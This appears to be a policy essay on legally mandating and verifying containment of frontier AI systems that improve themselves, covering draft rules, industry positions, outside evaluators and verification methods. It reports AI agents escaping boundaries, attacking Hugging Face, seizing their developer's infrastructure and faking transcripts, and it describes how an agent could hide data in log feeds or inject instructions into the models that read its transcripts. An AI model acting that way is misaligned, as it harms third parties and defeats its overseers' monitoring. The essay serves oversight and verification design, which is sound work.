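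The words "every model it helps to train" would cover almost everything a company like Anthropic builds. A narrower version could apply only when the system has changed training data, training code or grading software, but a developer would then have to track those changes reliably. A legislator could start with the broad version for the largest developers and let the agency grant exemptions.

The agency would also have to keep the list of outside connections confidential, since an attacker could use it to find ways in. Numbers such as 60 days and 72 hours will go out of date. Putting them in a schedule that the agency can revise solves this but gives officials more discretion.

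### Who wants binding rules

Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, says that countries should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. The containment clause only partly meets this demand, because it would let self-improvement continue inside a boundary. Brakel doesn't say in his statement how strict the limit should be or what evidence would end it. He also calls for investment in hardware that could verify an agreement between China and the United States. Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams.

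Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. His five principles for legislation are:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing, so that capabilities don't run ahead of safeguards.

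Containment is not on the list, but it would fit under risk assessment, which in his plan covers internal training and use as well as release.

Amodei's position has changed quickly. In June, he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because rules written too soon might have missed the real risks. In the same essay, he called for regulation modelled on aviation, with government power to block the release of a dangerous model. In November, he called for extending that power to training.

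thezvi doubts the premise behind all this, which he describes as the belief that operational excellence and moderate caution can make AI risks acceptable. If he is right, containment rules of the kind drafted above would make current systems safer but could give false confidence about much more capable ones.

OpenAI also supports mandatory rules. Reuters reported in September that the company was pushing for national safety requirements. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI does not intend its proposed international standards to involve licensing, model approval or compulsory review before release. Licensing differs from a standard mainly in timing, because it makes the developer wait for permission instead of letting it go ahead and answer for any violation later.

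OpenAI's approach may be adequate for much of AI regulation, but it is less suitable for deciding when a system may leave containment, because some steps out of containment are irreversible. The exit condition in the draft therefore works like a licence, even though a private reviewer could grant it. OpenAI could fairly object that a slow or timid reviewer would delay useful work. A deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would partly answer this.

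### Objections to making it law

Ball thinks prescriptive standards are premature. In Hyperdimensional, he predicts that officials who tried to write them now would probably make safety practices worse, and that advanced AI will itself change which standards are possible. This is a good argument against putting today's sandbox designs into a statute. It is less convincing against a duty to test the boundary, stop after a breach and report it, because these requirements would make sense with almost any technology. Ball also wrote before the summer's breaches, which gave regulators far more evidence. A law could also expire after three years unless legislators renewed it, so that a poor rule wouldn't last forever.

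Another objection is that regulation would protect the largest companies from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues in Freedom Bunker that firms with large legal teams will write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. His concern is plausible because the same testing cost would take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If testing a boundary cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on the tests, while one with $500 million would spend 10 percent.

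The draft clause exempts smaller developers unless they have trained a very large model. Such exemptions are the usual way to keep a requirement from favouring large companies, but a small company's agent can attack a stranger's server just as well as a large company's can. It would be better for governments to subsidise tests and provide secure environments that small developers can rent, although this would cost public money and would not entirely remove the advantage of size.

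Le Pogam's other complaint is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but ignores the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. This isn't quite fair, because in June Amodei called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and proposed limiting the blocking power to four risks. Still, an official with power over training could favour one company or punish another for its politics.

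Officials can intervene even without a new law, however. In June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to suspend global access to two Anthropic models, and the White House later restricted an OpenAI model to approved partners for 12 days, according to AI Central. Neither step used a statute written for the purpose. A containment law could give officials less freedom than they have now if it required published criteria, written reasons and court review, but a law with secret criteria, like those under the executive order, would give them more.

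Critics of Amodei's plan also point out that an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Freedom Bunker cites a Chinese model that ranks just behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei's answer is stricter export controls, which he hopes would preserve the American lead and give companies room to be careful. Containment is easier to defend against this objection than a long pause, but it would still slow American companies somewhat. Nobody knows how much it would slow them after the initial construction.

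### The likely route

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. President Trump could veto it. Any bill that hasn't passed by January, including the Kill Switch Act, will lapse with the old Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

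The states may move sooner, unless Congress overrides their laws. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), lawmakers who sponsored what they call the three strongest state laws described the summer's incidents as a "warning shot". An easy first step would be for California to add a few lines to SB 53 requiring developers to report when a model crosses a boundary, even if nobody gets hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' unauthorised internet access in May, weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

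## Who could verify containment, and what stands in the way

The draft clause needs an assessor to attack the boundary and a reviewer to judge the safety case. Each would need a current map of the network, its machines' settings, unedited logs, private conversations with staff and permission to break in. The developer's own employees can get all this most easily, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result.

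### The developer's own staff and board

Internal safety staff can read an alert minutes after it appears, and someone has to do that even if others also check containment. But the company pays their salaries and often gives them shares, so a finding that delays a release can cost them money. People higher up may be more independent. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and may ask for an outside review of its risk reports. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trustees had not asked for a review of the August report and thinks they should at least do so next time.

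Insiders can also overlook their own mistakes for a long time. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous content), according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A network barrier with a gap open that long would not contain an agent that keeps looking for one.

### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer and has continuing access. Six METR employees have had this role at Anthropic since October. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto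 METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

The exclusions matter little for containment, because a tester can find out whether a network barrier holds without knowing how the model behind it works. A more serious limitation is that a risk assessment team may not have the access a network engineer has. METR's short attack exercises come closer to what the clause requires. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In another, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises turned up new vulnerabilities,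 according to METR. That is a lot to learn from one or two people in three weeks, and a developer could afford to repeat it often.

METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is a separate project, and Anthropic had much broader rights to censor it. METR saw benchmark, computing and staffing data, code statistics, spending on AI agents, and internal documents on autonomous research. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. According to thezvi, METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included the analysis of what might slow further progress.

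METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers can check some of the arithmetic because the public report plots scores for both released and unreleased models. Anyone can also test the released models, but readers can't test the unreleased ones or tell whether the hidden evidence supports the same conclusions as the rest. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

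Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable defence for a study of research methods, but it would be a weak one for a report on containment, because knowing whether an agent could reach the internet on 3 October would not show anyone how to train a better model. A developer does have good reason to hide a flaw until it is fixed, so a rule could let it delay publication by, say, 90 days.

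METR's access was valuable even where readers can't check the evidence, because without it nobody outside Anthropic would have known how the company's public risk report compared with its internal data. METR compared the report, published in August, with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

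METR has also influenced Anthropic's reports before Anthropic published the final text. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its reviewers of the February risk report read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

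### The outside reports on the July incident

OpenAI set the scope of METR and Redwood's investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. It limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and supplied the data, which were the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The scope excluded the first unauthorised internet access in May, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues could therefore explain what the agents did and why, but not how the boundary had failed or whether OpenAI had fixed it. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims.

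OpenAI was helpful within these limits. The investigators had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data, and on the last visit gave them a more complete set of transcripts. OpenAI had the right to redact anything that was not public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

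The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They wrote that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They still reported findings that were damaging to OpenAI, but readers cannot tell which passages they softened.

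According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require outsiders to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI gave them only part of this access. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) also points to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

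Critics of these terms would prefer something like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which decides for itself what to examine after a plane crash and can demand documents. A similar agency could automatically take over the investigation after a serious containment breach. It would need its own specialists and would have to keep commercially sensitive evidence from the developer's rivals.

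### Paid auditors

The signatories of the White House accord have promised to use outside auditors, and commercial firms are starting to offer suitable services. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, plans to work with Anthropic on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic wants independent evaluators, which excludes any that hold its shares or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. A non-profit funded by donations can meet that condition more easily than a firm that depends on client fees.

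Financial auditing shows how fees can distort a verdict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that turned out to hide enormous losses.

Changing who hires the auditor can help a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the people who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

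A containment agency could copy this arrangement by charging developers a fee and assigning their assessors. But random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few firms can competently attack a frontier developer's network.

### Government institutes

AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the US, can offer expertise without charging the developer, and they have access to classified information about attackers. But developers decide how much to show them. OpenAI let AISI test an unreleased model with its hacking filters switched off, whereas Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

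Governments also have their own interests. They may want domestic companies to win, may buy those companies' products, or may have a political quarrel with one of them. An institute that tests dangerous models has to contain them, as AISI discovered in July, so someone would have to verify the institute's containment too.

A public body's main advantage is that a law can compel developers to cooperate with it. It could also read evidence too sensitive to publish. thezvi passes on a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should ask for METR's full report.

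### Is it the same system the next day?

Even a checker with excellent access has to establish that the configuration it inspected is the one the developer uses. Evaluators currently rely partly on the developer's own statements for this kind of assurance. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

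An inspector can rely less on such assurances by using a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The inspector keeps the hash of the approved settings and later compares it with the hash of the settings on a running machine. The same method works for saved copies of a model's weights, and an inspector who trusts the machine that calculates the hash doesn't need access to the weights.

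Hardware attestation is meant to provide that trust. A chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the computer starts, the chip calculates hashes of the software being loaded and signs them with the key, so a remote inspector can check what was loaded. Recent server processors and AI chips can already do this. But the developer owns the machines and has plenty of opportunity to tamper with them. In 2025 academic researchers with physical access extracted such keys from modern server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

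Attestation also can't rule out an undeclared network connection, because a machine can run exactly the approved software while a second connection links it to the internet. An inspector therefore has to compare the list of permitted connections with the physical equipment and try to reach outside networks from the agent's position.

Occasional inspections would miss many breaches. OpenAI's agents crossed the company's limits on and off between 26 May and 13 July. One inspection on a random day in each quarter would have had about an even chance of falling within those seven weeks, and would almost certainly have missed the much briefer breach in September.

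Signed logs can cover the time between visits. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, and the developer regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider. If someone later changes an old entry, the hashes no longer match. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to catch fraudulent website certificates.

A signature proves only that nobody changed an entry after signing it, not that the entry was true or that no entries were left out. For example, a log of the transcripts that agents faked in July would have carried valid signatures. The recording device therefore has to be outside any machine an agent might control, and it should record the commands and network traffic directly.

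### Training that nobody declared

A developer could follow every rule in its inspected cluster and train a successor somewhere else. An inspector can check for this by adding up the developer's computing power and accounting for how it was used. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each carrying out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year in total. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the draft clause, would use about 8 percent of that total. If trustworthy records account for 95 percent of the chips' time over the year, the remaining 5 percent is too little for such a run.

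But a developer can improve an existing model with far less compute. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would use about a quarter of one percent of the year's capacity, which would fit within that unexplained 5 percent. This kind of accounting is therefore good at ruling out a huge secret pretraining run but poor at ruling out a small reinforcement-learning run, which may matter more for self-improvement.

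The records might also be false. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a check in which a data centre that both sides trust repeats part of a declared workload. If a developer has misdescribed 2 percent of the segments of a training run, repeating 150 segments chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the false ones. For a run with 100,000 segments, that takes only 0.15 percent of the original computing power. Rounding differs slightly between machines, so the inspector has to tolerate small mismatches in the results.

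The same paper suggests dividing chips into small groups with slow connections between them. During large training runs, chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of corrections might be two terabytes, which would take more than four hours to send at one gigabit per second. A run with 100,000 such exchanges would take about 50 years. A developer that compressed the corrections a hundredfold could cut this to six months, so the speed limit on connections would have to tighten as compression improved. The method suits chips that serve customers, but not the cluster where a contained AI does research, because that cluster has to train models.

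Network measurements give a more direct view. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices, vetted by both sides, that log a random sample of the data moving between parts of a cluster. Training a model produces different traffic from answering customers' questions, so the sample could reveal a workload that does not match its description. Separate sensors could measure the chips' power use as a second check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture all the traffic for later verification. The gateway would not rely on a processor that one side might have rigged, but the design is still schematic, and the paper explicitly excludes undeclared chips.

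| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed logs | Nobody has changed the record since signing | Whether the record was true and complete | Routine in other industries |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a machine started with | Extra connections and physical tampering | On sale, but a determined owner may defeat it |
| Network measurement | What crosses a link, and whether traffic fits the declared work | Chips on networks that nobody is measuring | Ordinary equipment exists; devices that rivals could both trust are designs |
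| Computing-power accounts | No room for a very large hidden run among the declared chips | Small runs and undeclared chips | Possible from a developer's own records; outside verification is still research |
| Repeating part of a workload | The declared training really took place | Other work on other chips | Demonstrated in research |
| Power sensors | How hard the chips are working | What they are working on | Sensors are routine; interpreting them for AI is not |

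This is already enough to start with for a national containment law. A regulator can require signed logs, put its own measuring device on every outside connection and demand purchase records for chips. Anyone who then hides a data centre from the regulator commits fraud, which employees can report. Verification is much harder between governments that do not trust each other's records or witnesses.

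### Inspection can weaken the boundary

Every login given to an outsider and every cable installed for an inspection gives attackers another route in. An organisation that holds the secrets of several frontier developers is also an obvious target. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

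Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, is safer because they can query a model without having a copy of its weights. The developer can also send out a continuous feed of logs over one-way hardware, as it could from a disconnected cluster, if the inspector accepts having to visit to run a test.

A contained agent can still hide information in an outgoing feed, so the feed should have a fixed format and a limited rate, much as Lampson proposed in 1973 for the bill.

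The AI models that inspectors use are a less obvious risk. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of their reading to AI, and an agent that expects this could write instructions to the reading model in its transcript. If the reading model has internet access, the inspection gives the agent a new way out of containment. The reading model should therefore run in a sandbox too, and preferably come from a different developer.

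### Too few people, too much dependence

One person would need about five years to read the 1,300 transcripts from the July incident carefully, at eight hours each. An embedded evaluator faces a similar volume every week. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic has compared the arrangement with the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Krell replies that big banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

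He is right about a full audit, but a containment inspection can be narrower. Six people could not review everything Anthropic does, though they could plausibly pick a few connections at random each week, try to get through them, and read the alerts that follow. Money is also less of a constraint than it was, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Recruiting is harder, because people qualified to do this work can usually earn more at the companies they would be inspecting.

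METR depends on developers mainly for access. It refuses payment for its risk assessments but accepts free use of models, and it needs companies to invite it back. During a pilot assessment of several developers, it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to a reader's comment under the report, a footnote says that companies could drop out silently and that METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for future assessments. A law requiring developers to give an evaluator access would remove most of this pressure, since a company could no longer punish a critical report by refusing access.

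Several developers also rely on the same few organisations. Irregular, whose environment was involved in all of Anthropic's breaches, has also tested models for OpenAI, and METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A shared tester learns faster because it sees several companies' mistakes. But one wrong setting in its standard environment could expose all its clients, and a confidentiality agreement might stop it from warning them. Anthropic has since resumed external cyber testing with new safety controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). A rule should also require a testing firm to alert every client and the regulator when it finds a fault that others may share, even if its contracts require confidentiality.

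Evaluators and regulators would have an easier job if developers had to report more. Fist and colleagues point out that developers disclose most information about automated AI research voluntarily or not at all. Two federal bills would change this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require regular confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that can materially speed up AI research. Sarma and colleagues also found no systematic reporting of how much computing power developers give to AI-directed experiments, which an inspector needs to know to tell whether a cluster's activity is unusual.

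There is also no agreed standard for what "verified" means. An accountant auditing a company's books follows published rules, so another accountant can identify any departures from them. AI evaluators negotiate their scope, access and publication rights for each assessment. In October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These would make good minimum terms. For containment, an assessor should also have to state which routes it attacked, with what model and budget, and which parts of the boundary it did not test.

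### Verification between rivals

A rival state would be the most sceptical inspector. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, would have little reason to hide a breach, but they would have strong reasons to steal weights and research, and perhaps to accuse the other side falsely. Neither country has so far given the other access to a training environment.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. After a summit in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel is useful even without inspections. If an agent from one country attacks a power company in the other, quickly admitting that the agent came from a training run could keep the victim from treating the attack as an act of war.

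The United States would get part of the benefit of containing its own AI even if Chinese developers ignored an American law and caught up, which is the usual objection to containment. They might do so, and an American law can't contain a Chinese model. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company, and their main victim was also an American company. Any government, including China's, has reason to prevent such attacks whatever its rivals do.

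The objection is also stronger against some parts of the requirement than others. The boundary would probably delay a developer less than a 60-day wait before each model may work on its successor. A country could adopt the boundary on its own and make the length of the wait depend on whether other countries also accept a wait.

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want the US to prepare for an agreement without assuming that one will come. They want it to speed up the development of verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties", keep diplomatic options open and extend its lead over China. They think a larger lead would allow more time to manage the risks and give the US more leverage in negotiations. But pursuing that lead may hinder the other two aims, because a Chinese official who believes that the US wants inspections in order to stay ahead has little reason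 to open a data centre. The technology is still worth developing, because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some methods need development well before anyone signs an agreement.

Arms control offers one encouraging precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, and their counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah. They measured what came out and did not need to see how the other side built its missiles. A gateway that records traffic at the edge of a data centre applies the same idea and protects research secrets better than inspecting the inside of the building would.

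Model weights are much harder to spot than missiles, because they fit on a few disks that someone can carry past the gateway in a bag. Secret facilities are also easier to run for AI than for missiles. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs well over 100 megawatts, which shows up in satellite pictures and electricity records. But a thousand chips need only one or two megawatts, about as much as a modest factory, and could carry out the run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations from the example above in 90 days. An international agreement could therefore cover the largest clusters long before it could rule out small-scale self-improvement by someone who already has a strong model's weights.

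The two governments could start by inviting each other's engineers to attack a prototype gateway in a data centre with no valuable models in it, which would require very little trust. They could publish the flaws together. If the device survived several rounds of attacks, they would have it ready to install when a treaty became politically possible.
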